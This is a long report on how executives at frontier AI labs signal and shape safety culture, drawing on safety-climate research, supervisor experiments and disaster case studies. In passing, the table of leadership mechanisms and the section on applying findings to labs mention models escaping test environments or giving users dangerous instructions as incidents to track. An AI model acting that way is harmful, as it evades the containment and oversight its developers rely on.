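# How leaders set and signal safety culture at AI labs

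## Safety culture and the means by which leaders shape it

Safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organization treats danger when safety competes with other goals. The term spread after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, first among nuclear engineers and later in aviation, rail, medicine and chemical manufacturing. Writers on AI now apply it to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Executives at a lab decide when to release a model, how much to test it first and who may hold it back. Their staff infer from those decisions how much safety matters.

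Leaders of AI labs have had more room than leaders in older industries to decide how much risk to accept. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the tolerable frequency of catastrophic failure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found no AI developer that had explicitly set such a limit for itself. Developers were setting it implicitly through the safeguards they chose. Several labs publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that specify which model capabilities require which safeguards, but each lab interprets its own framework and can revise it.

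### Culture and climate

The Safety Council of the US Department of Transportation defines an organization as having a safety culture when its people's values and actions show that they put safety ahead of "competing goals and demands". This definition, which appears on the cover of the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Culture* (2017), describes a good safety culture. This report also uses the term for bad safety cultures, in which people habitually put other goals ahead of safety.

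Much of this writing borrows its idea of culture from Schein's *Organizational Culture* (1990), which defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops as it solves its problems, finds to work well enough, and so teaches to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. The paper separates culture into three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as the office, the dress code and the published charter. Values are the reasons people give when asked. Assumptions lie beneath both, and members take them for granted and seldom discuss them. At an AI lab, the artifact might be a safety framework on the company website, the value might be "we test before we release", and the assumption might be that a rival will release the same capability within months whatever anyone does. Staff could settle many arguments on the basis of that assumption without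 anyone stating it.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is employees' shared perception, measured by survey, of how much priority safety really gets. Griffin and Curcuruto's review chapter gives the standard definition as "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship (2004)* ties those perceptions to a particular moment, so climate can change between surveys while the underlying assumptions stay the same. Schein called climate a surface manifestation of culture and doubted that questionnaires could reach the deeper levels at all, because their writers have to guess in advance which dimensions matter. Researchers can nonetheless survey hundreds of workgroups, and statistical findings in this field mostly describe climate.

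### Why staff read trade-offs and discount slogans

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that employees judge the importance of safety from the pattern of a company's policies, procedures and daily practices, many of which are inconsistent. No single procedure shows how much safety counts, because a company could require a safety check under almost any ranking of safety against speed. Employees therefore look at which goal wins when two conflict, work out which conduct the company is likely to reward, and act accordingly. Zohar (2014) makes the same point about factories, where employees look at the priority of safety spending relative to production speed and cost.

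Leaders' espoused priority is the goal they say comes first, and their enacted priority is the one their choices put first when goals conflict. The two look the same when there is no conflict, so a chief executive can put safety first in every speech without having given up anything for it.

Some field evidence supports this account. Zohar and Luria cite their earlier study of army units, which examined how supervisors decided when safety conflicted with the mission. The proportion of decisions that favored safety predicted how high a priority soldiers thought safety had (the level of the safety climate), and the consistency of the decisions predicted how far soldiers agreed with one another (the climate's strength). These findings do not prove that the decisions caused the perceptions, but they are what one would expect if people infer priorities from how leaders resolve such conflicts.

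A lab might announce a launch for the first of the month and then learn, ten days before, that the team testing whether the new model can help an attacker break into computer networks needs three more weeks. The leaders can delay the launch, though this will disappoint customers and might lose the lab its lead over a rival. Everyone at the lab will know that the leaders accepted those consequences to give the team more time.

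Leaders can cut a safety test short. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters imply for AI, describes two similar cases (AUC is a common score for model performance). At Chernobyl, the plant postponed a safety test for many hours, into the night, to keep power output high for nearby factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognize the hazardous condition that resulted. The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine USS *Scorpion* and dropped safety-critical work to return it to service sooner. The submarine was later lost with its crew.

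A less visible option is to keep both the date and the test but change what counts as passing. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran an internal stress test and found the bank's bond portfolio vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, sales of bonds at a loss set off the run that brought the bank down. The equivalent at a lab would be rewriting a danger threshold in the same week that a model crosses it. Outsiders might never notice, but the people who ran the test would, and they would probably tell their colleagues.

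Employees learn little from a single choice between a safety test and a launch date, because they look for a pattern. Suppose a lab faces ten of these conflicts in a year. If its leaders protect the test nine times, employees will expect them to do so again, and an engineer who finds something odd the night before a launch will expect thanks for reporting it. If they protect it five times, with no clear pattern, employees will disagree about what happens next, and many will keep quiet to be safe. If they never protect it, the safety climate is low but strong, because everyone agrees that the launch date takes priority. Zohar and Luria note that a practice only has to be unequivocal and stable to produce this kind of low climate.

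Launch delays can be a misleading sign of how much a lab's leaders value safety. A delay may owe more to a software bug or a shortage of chips than to safety concerns, and staff who know this will read less into it than the press does. A well-run lab may also have fewer conflicts between safety and release dates. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk work before the final training run starts, so that less of it is left to cut when there is commercial pressure to meet a release date. Employees of a lab that followed this advice would see few dramatic delays and would have to judge their leaders by how they plan.

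### Schein's embedding mechanisms

Staff watch several things, including decisions about launch dates. Schein called whatever leaders do that teaches staff the organization's assumptions "embedding mechanisms". He listed five primary mechanisms in 1990 and six in 2010, when he added how leaders allocate resources. The journal supplement *Embedding Mechanisms* reproduces the 2010 list. For each mechanism, the right-hand column below gives one thing an employee of an AI lab could observe.

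| Primary mechanism | Something an employee could observe |
|---|---|
| What leaders regularly attend to, measure and control | Whether the chief executive's weekly review opens with unresolved safety findings or with user growth |
| How leaders react to critical incidents and crises | Whether, after a model escapes its test environment, leaders first ask how it happened or who is to blame |
| How leaders allocate resources | Whether the safety team keeps its share of computing time when a large training run falls behind |
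| What leaders deliberately model, teach and coach | Whether an executive's favorite project goes through the same safety review as everyone else's |
| How leaders allocate rewards and status | Whether praise and bonuses reach the researcher whose finding delayed a launch, or only the team that shipped |
| Whom leaders recruit, select, promote and remove | What sort of person replaces a departing head of safety, and with how much authority |

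Schein's account of crises shows how quickly a group can learn a norm from its leader's behavior. He drew it from training groups, in which psychologists watched strangers form a working group. In his example, a member attacks the leader, the leader hits back, the others say nothing or murmur approval, and the attacker apologizes. Because tension is high and everyone is watching, the group acquires a norm in those few moments that nobody attacks the leader. If the pattern recurs, the norm becomes a belief and then an assumption. If the leader had answered the criticism instead, a different norm would have formed. Much the same could happen at a company meeting where an engineer asks the chief executive why a test ended early. The audience would remember the reply, and what happened to the engineer, much longer than the handbook's paragraph on speaking up.

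Founders teach slowly by example. Their beliefs provide the first model of how the company should work, and the group learns from experience which of those beliefs succeed. Schein thought this influence weakens as a company grows, because its parts accumulate their own experiences and leaders increasingly find groups whose assumptions they cannot change. A lab's product division and its safety researchers may come to hold quite different views of what counts as a normal risk, even under the same chief executive.

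Schein ranked a secondary set of mechanisms below the six primary ones: organizational structure, systems and procedures, rituals, the design of buildings, stories about people and events, and formal statements of philosophy. He ranked these lower because they reinforce a culture only when they agree with the primary mechanisms. A safety committee, for example, is part of an organization's structure, but employees learn how much the committee matters from how leaders react when it objects to a release. Staff likewise treat a charter or an executive's essay as a promise and check it against leaders' conduct.

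Secondary mechanisms are also ambiguous. Schein warned that artifacts are easy to see but hard to decipher, and that the lesson of a company story is unclear to anyone who does not know the assumptions behind it. Kroll and colleagues recall that the chief operating officer of Meta named her personal conference room "Only Good News", and they take the name as a sign of a culture in which problems with the products came second to growth. They may be right, but a manager who welcomed bad news could choose the same name as a joke, and an employee could tell the difference only by seeing how she responded to bad news.

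### What kind of theory this is

Schein built his account from what he called clinical research, in which a consultant observes a company while helping it with a problem the company has defined. The method gives access to boardrooms and pay decisions from which companies normally exclude researchers, and Schein argued that these are sometimes the only places to observe a culture's origins. He acknowledged that clinical work lacks the breadth of an ethnography and the rigor of quantitative tests, and in 1990 he described his field as still seeking hypotheses. He added that psychology had few good models of how groups learn anything in common.

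Schein's two main cases show the kind of assumptions such work can uncover. At the "Action Company", a fast-growing technology manufacturer still under its founder, employees assumed that truth emerges from open argument and that each person must "do the right thing" even against the boss's orders. At the "Multi Company", a century-old chemical firm, they assumed that truth comes from senior and better educated people, and that a job is its holder's private turf. They treated unsolicited information from a colleague as an intrusion. When Schein left memos with one department to pass on to others, they almost never arrived. A safety warning that had to pass between departments might well have been lost in the same way, and people writing a safety survey would not have thought to ask about turf.

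However, two cases cannot show that six mechanisms matter more than six others, or that a leader who changes one of them will change the culture. Schein provided no comparison groups or measured accident rates. The climate studies give some independent support to his claim that people infer priorities from what their superiors do under pressure. The rest of his theory is an experienced consultant's ranking of what he observed, and is most useful as a list of things to examine.

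### The objection that culture cannot be installed

Early writers on safety culture hoped it would be a management tool. Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, quotes a 1989 paper in which Barry Turner and others aimed to establish what makes a good safety culture and how managers could "change and improve" the ones they had. The sociologist Susan Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, found that references to safety culture had more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and that most authors treated culture either as a set of attitudes that cause accidents or as something managers can engineer. She thought both views were mistaken, because culture emerges from what people do together, including their conflicts, and no one can turn it into a tool that reliably prevents accidents. She also thought that when a company explains an accident by its culture, attention tends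 to settle on the attitudes of the workers with the least authority and away from the executives who chose the technology and set the schedule.

Kroll and colleagues apply this argument to AI. Following Silbey, they warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. In their account, a safety culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. They are equally wary of appointing an official critic. In experiments on group decisions, an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the others know that the dissent is a formality. A critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over the decision may give a company only the appearance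 of scrutiny.

If they are right, leaders still decide who has the authority to stop a release and what earns a promotion. They also decide whether the company will treat a given kind of warning as decisive, before anybody knows which product it will delay. Kroll and colleagues find a working example in site reliability engineering, the discipline Google and other large technology companies use to keep their services running. It relies mainly on the error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a service may have over a period. Once a service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Kroll and colleagues argue that this works because executives committed to it in advance. Executives often keep the power to override the error budget, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

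Under this approach, the chief executive of the lab with the unfinished test would announce in January that no model ships before the network-attack test is complete, name the person who can hold the launch, and promise to explain any exception in writing to the whole staff. These steps would change how the lab handles the testers' report when it arrives ten days before the launch, but they would not create a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the precedent. Reliable service is good for business, so a company has its own reasons to keep the bargain. Where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, they expect regulation to bind the company instead.

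The objection weakens some accounts of leadership more than others. Campos and colleagues write that the "tone at the top", the example and messages that senior leaders give about conduct and risk, ultimately drives all aspects of a risk culture. That claim is hard to defend if culture also grows out of rivalry between departments and the separate experience of each group. Schein's account is less vulnerable because he described culture as joint learning in which leaders make attempts and only partly succeed. The levers that Kroll and colleagues leave in leaders' hands, such as incentives and decisions made under pressure, also overlap heavily with Schein's primary mechanisms. Kroll and colleagues differ from the managerial reading of his work over how much control anyone using those levers should expect.

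### Injuries and catastrophes

Most research on safety climate concerns injuries to workers, such as falls, burns and crushed hands. Griffin and Curcuruto report that a better climate is associated with better safety outcomes in health care, manufacturing, mining, transport and energy production. Campos and colleagues observe that AI labs' safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Kroll and colleagues dispute that emphasis. They reject the framing of AI as a disaster in itself and think that speculation about future systems distracts from harms that present systems already cause. But several of the disasters they draw lessons from, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, were rare and very large, and such events behave differently from injuries.

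The main difference is how fast an organization can learn. A factory with forty injuries a year will see within months whether a new practice helps. The American standard for catastrophic failure in aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. At rates like that, a clean record is very weak evidence of how safe a company is. If a lab's risk of disaster is one in a hundred per year, it has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. If careless decisions make the risk five times as high, the chance is still about 60 percent, so careless leaders would probably have a clean record too.

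Large accidents also have different causes from individual injuries. A worker who skips a machine guard endangers mainly himself, and a nearby supervisor can see and correct the mistake. Kroll and colleagues stress that large accidents often arise from interactions among parts that each work as designed, so there may be no unsafe act for a supervisor to see. The decisions that matter may be budget or design choices made years earlier by people who never visit the site. Most victims of a catastrophic AI failure would also be people outside the lab, so its staff would lack the self-interest that makes a machine operator careful.

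Researchers have tried to adapt the concept of safety climate to sites that make or handle highly hazardous chemicals. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) defines process safety climate at these sites as employees' perceptions of the policies, procedures and practices that concern process safety. A survey based on this definition would ask about the systems that contain the chemicals, whereas an ordinary safety climate survey might ask about hard hats. An AI lab could similarly ask its staff how much priority dangerous-capability tests and model security get when a deadline is close. The way employees infer priorities from trade-offs ought to carry over to AI labs, since it concerns how people read their superiors, whatever the hazard. It is much less certain that a better climate leads to fewer catastrophes, because almost no organization has had enough catastrophes to measure the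 effect.

Companies that face rare disasters therefore have to learn from smaller signs. Kroll and colleagues describe organizations with unusually good records that treat anomalies and near misses as information about the state of the whole system and rehearse failures before they happen. This habit is hard to keep up because each time a team accepts an anomaly and nothing bad follows, the anomaly looks a little more normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of *Challenger*. If a lab shortens three tests and suffers no harm, its staff may well conclude that short tests are safe, even though they have gained very little evidence for it.

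## Does leadership change accident rates?

Ordinary workplaces are the best place to test whether leaders affect safety, because they have enough injuries for researchers to count. Many studies compare employees' ratings of their leaders with how safely those employees work or how often they get hurt. Most are small, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to larger samples. The usual result is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A negative correlation between trust in managers and injuries means that injuries tend to be fewer where trust is higher, but it doesn't show that the trust prevented them.

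### Leadership styles

Much of this research sorts leaders by style. *Safety leadership* (Clarke, 2012) pooled studies of two styles. Transformational leaders inspire subordinates to pursue the organization's goals through their own development. Transactional leaders give people defined tasks and set clear expectations. A transformational plant manager might talk about why the work matters and ask everyone to look out for one another, while a transactional one would specify which checks must come before a restart. Clarke found that both styles help engage staff in safety efforts and get them to follow safety policies.

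Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues compared leadership styles more broadly, using 175 articles covering 104,364 employees in North America, Europe and Asia. *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022), a summary from their university's Haskayne School of Business, describes five styles. Task-oriented leaders make clear what each person should do. Relational leaders look after their relationships with employees. Change-oriented leaders, including transformational ones, appeal to vision and inspiration. Passive leaders avoid acting until mistakes arise, and destructive leaders often abuse people.

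Task-oriented leadership had the largest effect on safety climate, and on employees' motivation, compliance with rules and participation in safety activities. Relational leadership had the second-largest effect on climate and the largest on attitudes to safety. Transformational leadership had a sizeable effect only on climate and participation. Passive leadership was associated with more injuries, and destructive leadership with worse results on every measure. Lyubykh and colleagues suggest that employees find clear instructions easier to act on than an inspiring but ambiguous message, and task-oriented leadership was particularly effective where people perceived high risks. If the same is true of AI labs, a chief executive who tells staff which test must finish before a launch may improve safety climate more than one who speaks movingly about the dangers of AI.

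*How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) combined 136 studies of 38 possible influences on safety climate, including leadership, job demands and personality. The quality of relationships at work had the strongest association with safety climate, ahead of an organization's general climate and its leadership. This ranking may understate leaders' influence, because relationships at work included how well employees get on with their own managers. Leaders also influence workloads and deadlines, which He and colleagues count as features of the job.

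Most of these 136 studies measured climate and its supposed causes at the same time. An employee who likes her boss may rate both the boss and the company's safety favorably, and a supervisor may find it easier to lead well in a company that is already safe. He et al. add that researchers usually arrive after a company's climate has formed, so they seldom observe what formed it.

### From climate to injuries

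A better climate prevents harm only if it changes what people do. In the standard theory, climate affects what employees know about safety and how motivated they are, which affects how they behave and eventually how often they get hurt. A 2009 meta-analysis by Christian, Bradley and colleagues supported this sequence, according to He and colleagues. Christian and colleagues also found that a group's shared perceptions were more strongly associated with injuries than one person's perceptions.

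However, Christian and colleagues combined studies that counted injuries after the climate survey with studies that counted them before it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) analyzed the two kinds of study separately. It also separated individuals' perceptions from those of groups, which could be anything from a work team to a whole organization. Its main results were as follows.

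| Comparison | Corrected correlation | Number of results | Combined sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group climate and later injuries | −.24 | 11 | 448 |
| Injuries and later group climate | −.29 | 10 | 251 |
| Injuries and later individual perceptions of climate | −.16 | 32 | 16,011 |
| Group's view of management commitment and later injuries | −.30 | 10 | 431 |
| Injuries and group's later view of management commitment | −.22 | 6 | 120 |
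| Group's view of management safety practices and later injuries | −.09 | 6 | 195 |

"Corrected" means that Beus and colleagues adjusted for the imperfect reliability of climate surveys, which makes a raw correlation look slightly weaker than the real one. They could not make the same adjustment for injury counts.

The correlation between perceived management commitment and later injuries is −.30. Squaring it shows that the two measures share about 9 percent of their variation. For safety climate as a whole, the figure is about 6 percent. The rest of the variation in injuries is linked to other factors, such as machinery, staff experience and luck. These figures do not mean that better managers would prevent 9 percent of injuries, because the shared variation may have another cause.

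A correlation of −.30 is modest but useful. If both measures followed bell curves, a group in the top half for perceived commitment would have about a 60 percent chance of being in the half with fewer injuries, compared with 50 percent if the measures were unrelated. An insurer with a thousand client factories could profit from knowing this, but a factory manager could not use it to tell whether anyone will get hurt next month.

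The relationship also varies considerably between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between group climate and later injuries ranges from −.65 in some settings to .18 in others. For perceived management commitment, the range was much narrower, −.41 to −.18, and excluded zero. They therefore called management commitment the most robust predictor of injuries among the aspects of climate they examined.

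The weak result for management safety practices is puzzling, because staff supposedly infer commitment from what managers do. Staff may judge commitment from many observations, including whether managers put safety or production first when the two conflicted, while their answers to a question about practices may show only that a practice exists. That would fit Zohar and Luria's argument that a single procedure reveals little about priorities. But the evidence is too thin to show that practices matter less. The uncorrected figure for practices has a margin of error from −.35 to .19, which overlaps with the margin for commitment. Safety procedures and safety communication each had a correlation of +.19 with later injuries, meaning that better procedures and communication were associated with more injuries. But each of those correlations rests on four results and a combined sample of 96, and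 dangerous workplaces may write more procedures.

### Which comes first

Beus and colleagues argue that many earlier studies reversed cause and effect. A researcher would survey a factory's employees, compare their answers with injury records from the preceding year, and conclude that a poor safety climate had led to more injuries. But the injuries happened before the survey, and employees who have seen a colleague break a limb have good reason to think less of management's commitment to safety.

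Most of the people in the data were in studies that counted injuries from before the survey. Beus and colleagues found only one study of individual perceptions that counted injuries afterward, and it covered 49 workers. More recently, *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (2024) also used injuries from the 12 months before the survey. Its first survey wave covered 17,627 people in 275 US fire departments. Each extra point for management commitment was associated with 2 percent lower odds of injury, and each extra point for supervisors' support with 5 percent lower odds. However, some firefighters may have rated their superiors lower because they had been hurt.

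Counting injuries after the survey is better but does not settle whether leadership affects accident rates. Suppose a warehouse has a badly designed loading dock. Several people get hurt there this year, the staff give management a poor rating in December, and several more get hurt next year. The poor rating predicts next year's injuries, but the dock caused both. Some questionnaires make this worse by asking how dangerous the job is, which measures the work rather than the priority of safety. Among individuals, answers about job risk correlated at −.23 with past injuries, compared with −.16 for safety climate as a whole.

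The correlation of −.24 between safety climate and later injuries therefore doesn't show how much a better climate reduces injuries. Beus and colleagues think influence runs in both directions, and they call the gap between −.24 and the correlation between injuries and later climate (−.29) very small. Injuries could damage employees' trust in management, and employees who lose that trust might take less care. Perceived management commitment gives more support to the view that leaders matter, because it predicted later injuries (−.30) better than injuries predicted it (−.22). With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

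The evidence on what supervisors do is somewhat better. Zohar and Luria's *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (2004) used supervisors' usual ways of handling situations as a stand-in for their practices. Groups whose supervisors usually gave safety priority had a better climate, and climate accounted for part of the relationship between supervisors' habits and injuries over the next six months. The study measured habits and climate before injuries, which is the right order for testing whether they affect injuries, but a hazard like the loading dock could still affect all three measures.

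Injury records are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a reward. A manager whose staff are afraid to report injuries may therefore have fewer on record than one whose staff report every cut. This would hide some of the benefit of good leadership and allow managers to lower their recorded injury rates by discouraging reports.

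### Experiments with supervisors

In an experiment, the researcher decides which supervisors will change their behavior, so earlier injuries cannot explain the change. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) gave line supervisors weekly feedback based on repeated interviews with their workers. The interviews established how often a supervisor's interactions with workers concerned safety, which indicated how the supervisor ranked safety against speed and schedules. Each supervisor's section manager received the same information.

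*Managerial support and feedback consequences on behavioral safety maintenance*, a later article on why safety programs last or fail, reports that Zohar's method led workers to use hearing protection more and significantly reduced minor injuries. Observers can see whether workers are wearing earplugs, so this measure avoids many of the problems of surveys. Zohar and Luria (2003) described three more interventions in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, and the later article reports similar results from these, at an oil refinery and two food factories. But *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), a systematic review, classes the three as simple before-and-after series with no comparison group, so new equipment or a quiet season could have produced some of the improvement.

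Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, randomly assigned supervisors to experimental and control groups. Those in the experimental groups had two individual feedback sessions on how far they combined safety with productivity in everyday conversation, and those in the control groups had none. The feedback was based on seven to nine workers' descriptions of their most recent exchange with each supervisor. The researchers gave out questionnaires eight weeks before and eight weeks after the 12-week program. Zohar's conference slides on the study list 14 experimental and 14 control workgroups, and two safety experts who carried out blind safety audits. The program was cheap because graduate students ran the sessions, using bar graphs of data that undergraduates had collected.

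Zohar concluded that supervisors can improve safety climate by changing the messages they give. The study measured safe behavior by questionnaire, and that result was "contrary to expectations", which Zohar attributed to the project's methodology. The trial is good evidence that what supervisors talk about affects what workers think the company wants, but weaker evidence that workers then take fewer risks.

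*Effects of a Workplace Intervention Targeting Psychosocial Risk Factors* (2015) reports that little was known about programs to improve safety communication and climate apart from the work of Zohar and colleagues. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) still found only a handful of intervention studies, mainly on supervisors. Its field experiment covered 520 health care employees in five organizations. The intervention and control groups had similar scores at the start, and afterwards the intervention group scored higher on both safety climate and safe behavior. Within that group, scores were higher among employees whose supervisors had supported the program. Hospitals are closer to AI labs than canneries are, because much of the staff is professional and most of the people at risk are not employees.

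### Senior managers

Experiments on supervisors provide little evidence about the effect of a change in senior leadership, because a supervisor speaks to the same dozen people every day while a chief executive may never meet most of the staff. RAND Europe reviewed the evidence on senior managers for an international standards committee. The resulting report, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), covers 80 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and excludes studies of supervisors and middle managers. Senior managers who set safety objectives, visited sites, monitored safety indicators and encouraged open reporting tended to have safer workplaces. The evidence on tying executives' pay to safety was mixed.

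Only one of the 80 studies was a randomized trial, and none was a meta-analysis. Another 36 were large or comparative studies, and most of the 80 were correlational. The RAND Europe researchers found that senior management is linked to safety outcomes but could draw no firm conclusions about cause and effect. They graded the studies by design but did not assess how well each was carried out.

Some findings show how hard these correlations are to interpret. In one study, companies whose chief executives had worked in several industries had 12.7 percent lower injury and illness rates. In another, companies whose chief executives appeared greedier had 9.5 percent fewer recorded safety failures, which the researchers attributed to the executives' concern for their reputations. But a case study of the Soma mining disaster in Türkiye blamed self-centered managers for putting production before safety.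 The lower figure for companies with greedier executives might reflect either better safety or less complete recording of failures.

The randomized trial (Schwatka, Dally and colleagues, 2022, in *Small + Safe + Well*) offered owners and senior leaders of small businesses in Colorado six hours of in-person training, up to three coaching sessions and an online tool for tracking their goals. One year later, employees reported no improvement in safety leadership, safety climate, their own behavior or their well-being, whether or not their leaders had taken the training. Scores for companies' formal policies rose in both groups, perhaps because every company in the trial had access to a separate advisory program. RAND Europe's review instead credits the training with this rise.

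The trial was too weak to show that training leaders is useless. Only 36 businesses and 250 employees remained in the analysis, or 9 percent of the employees who answered the first survey. Some businesses postponed or declined the training, so Schwatka and colleagues compared companies by the training they took rather than by their random assignment. Leaders who make time for a safety course may differ from those who do not. A year may also be too short for employees to notice a change in their leaders' behavior.

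Summaries of the review make stronger claims than the review does. Lloyd's Register Foundation's briefing rates the overall strength of evidence as moderate, yet also states that leadership practices "directly and indirectly improve safety". Gaulin's article in the trade magazine *Lab Manager*, *New Global Report Connects Senior Leadership to Workplace Safety Outcomes*, goes further and describes visible leadership as "proven" to improve safety, although the review contains no such proof.

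### Applying the findings to AI labs

Industrial safety researchers can agree on what to count. Under US rules, an employer must record an injury that leads to death, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. AI labs have no agreed equivalent for the risks their models create. A lab could count the times a model broke out of a test environment, gave a user dangerous instructions or reached customers before a test was finished, but these events might range from trivial to nearly disastrous. The total would also depend on how hard the lab looked for incidents. A lab that doubled its monitoring would probably record more of them and look worse than a careless rival, much as a factory looks worse when its employees start reporting their injuries.

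There is also little evidence about severe accidents. When Beus and colleagues looked only at injuries serious enough for the US rules, they found just two results on whether climate predicts them. The combined sample was 50, and the average correlation was −.08, with a margin of error wide enough to include both zero and a moderate effect. With so little evidence on serious injuries, we can't conclude much about catastrophes. Climate surveys also predicted injuries less well when injuries were counted over a longer period, which matters for AI labs because a decision about how to train or secure a model might not cause harm for years.

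Employees also correct their opinions when they see injuries. In a factory with a complacent manager, people get hurt and the survey scores fall. Catastrophes are too rare to have this effect, so staff at an AI lab could keep giving their leaders high marks for years while the risk increased.

The scores may also mislead because they leave out people who have quit. He and colleagues draw on a theory that an organization's climate depends on who joins it, whom it selects and who stays. If researchers who distrust a lab's leaders resign, the average score among those who remain will rise even if the leaders behave no differently. Staff who own shares in the lab may also be reluctant to criticize it, even in an anonymous survey. A lab could reduce these errors by surveying people as they leave and comparing the answers with records of what happened to tests and launch dates.

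The industrial studies cannot be repeated across frontier labs, because detecting a correlation of −.30 with reasonable confidence takes a sample of about 85 and there are only a handful of labs. But a single large lab has many teams and could run a version of Zohar and Polachek's trial. It would choose half of its research managers at random and tell them every few weeks how their teams had understood their recent remarks about deadlines and safety tests. Auditors who did not know which managers had received the feedback would then check how many required tests each team had finished before release. They would need to inspect the work itself, because counting reported problems would make managers look worse if their teams had become more willing to report them.

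## How priorities pass from chief executives to teams

In a large company, the chief executive's priorities have to reach most staff through other managers. The theory of multilevel safety climate holds that employees form one view of the priority top management gives to safety and a separate view of the priority their own boss gives it.

The two views can differ because senior executives and supervisors do different jobs. Executives set a policy, such as a rule that nobody runs a machine without its guard, and approve the procedures for applying it. A supervisor decides what to do when the guard jams and an order is late. A worker may believe that top management is serious about guards but still expect her supervisor to tell her to carry on without one.

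Zohar and Luria give several reasons why supervisors have this discretion. Written procedures can't cover every situation, and they often conflict, because a company wants both speed and care. Supervisors also have their own beliefs about how to apply the rules, and their relationships with individual workers depend only partly on formal procedure.

### Differences between groups in one factory

Zohar and Luria tested the theory on 3,952 production workers in 401 groups at 36 metal, food, plastics and chemical plants. Workers rated top management on 16 statements, including whether it "considers safety when setting production speed and schedules". They rated their direct supervisor on another 16, including whether he or she refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind. Over the next three months, observers visited each group at seven random times and recorded how much of the behavior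 they saw was safe.

Company climate correlated at .41 with group climate, and group climate correlated at .38 with safe behavior. When Zohar and Luria controlled for group climate, company climate was no longer a statistically significant predictor of behavior. They concluded that company climate affects behavior entirely through group climate. If that is right, the correlation between company climate and behavior should be about .41 × .38, or .16. It was .20, so any direct effect would be small.

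One explanation for supervisors' influence is that their rewards are frequent and immediate. A worker may get praise, criticism or a better shift from her supervisor within a day, while a pay rise or transfer may depend on an annual review. People tend to give too much weight to consequences that come often and soon, even when distant ones matter more to them.

Group climate varied a great deal under the same top management. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, averaged 0.60 points within a plant on a five-point scale, compared with 0.72 across all 401 groups, so roughly 70 percent of the variation was between groups in the same plant. A worker who changed teams within a plant could therefore experience almost as large a change as one who moved to another company. Zohar and Luria attribute the differences to supervisors' discretion, but they didn't measure discretion directly. Some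 of the spread probably came from differences in the work, and some from chance, since the average group had only about ten respondents.

Supervisors can also be stricter about safety than their superiors. Among groups whose safety climate scores differed greatly from their company's, 84 percent scored higher. Zohar and Luria infer that senior managers tolerate extra caution more readily than extra haste, perhaps only when the caution has little downside. However, workers on average rated top management higher (3.69) than their own supervisors (3.37), which is hard to reconcile with the 84 percent figure.

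In theory, executives can narrow supervisors' discretion by setting clear priorities and writing detailed procedures. Hofmann, in *Closing the Gap*, cites research by Zohar and a colleague as showing that a strong safety culture at the top makes safety non-negotiable, so a middle manager is less likely to take money from the safety budget. Zohar and Luria's 2005 study gives only weak support to the idea that executives can narrow discretion. Groups differed less in plants where workers agreed about top management's priorities (a correlation of −.19) and where procedures were more detailed (−.24). Zohar and Luria call both results statistically significant, but with 36 plants a correlation has to reach about .33 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

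Later research also casts doubt on the claim that company climate works only through supervisors. *Multilevel Safety Climate and Safety Performance in the Construction Industry* found that supervisors and co-workers accounted for only part of the relationship between top management's commitment and safety performance, so senior managers may also influence some workers directly.

Supervisors also influence workers through their own behavior. Lucianetti and colleagues (2020), in *Walking the talk*, studied 579 employees and their supervisors in 161 groups. Spector, summarizing the study in *Modeling Workplace Safety*, writes that supervisors who followed the safety rules had employees who did so too, and that their workplaces had fewer accidents.

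### From the chief executive to injuries

Zohar and Luria's study begins with top management as a whole. *Safety in the C-Suite* (Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr, 2016) begins with the chief executive and uses surveys of three groups in 54 Canadian organizations.

| Who answered | Number | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Members of top management teams | 229 | The priority their chief executive gave to safety |
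| Supervisors | 1,398 | The priority top management gave to safety |
| Frontline employees | 2,714 | Their supervisors' support for safety, and their own injuries |

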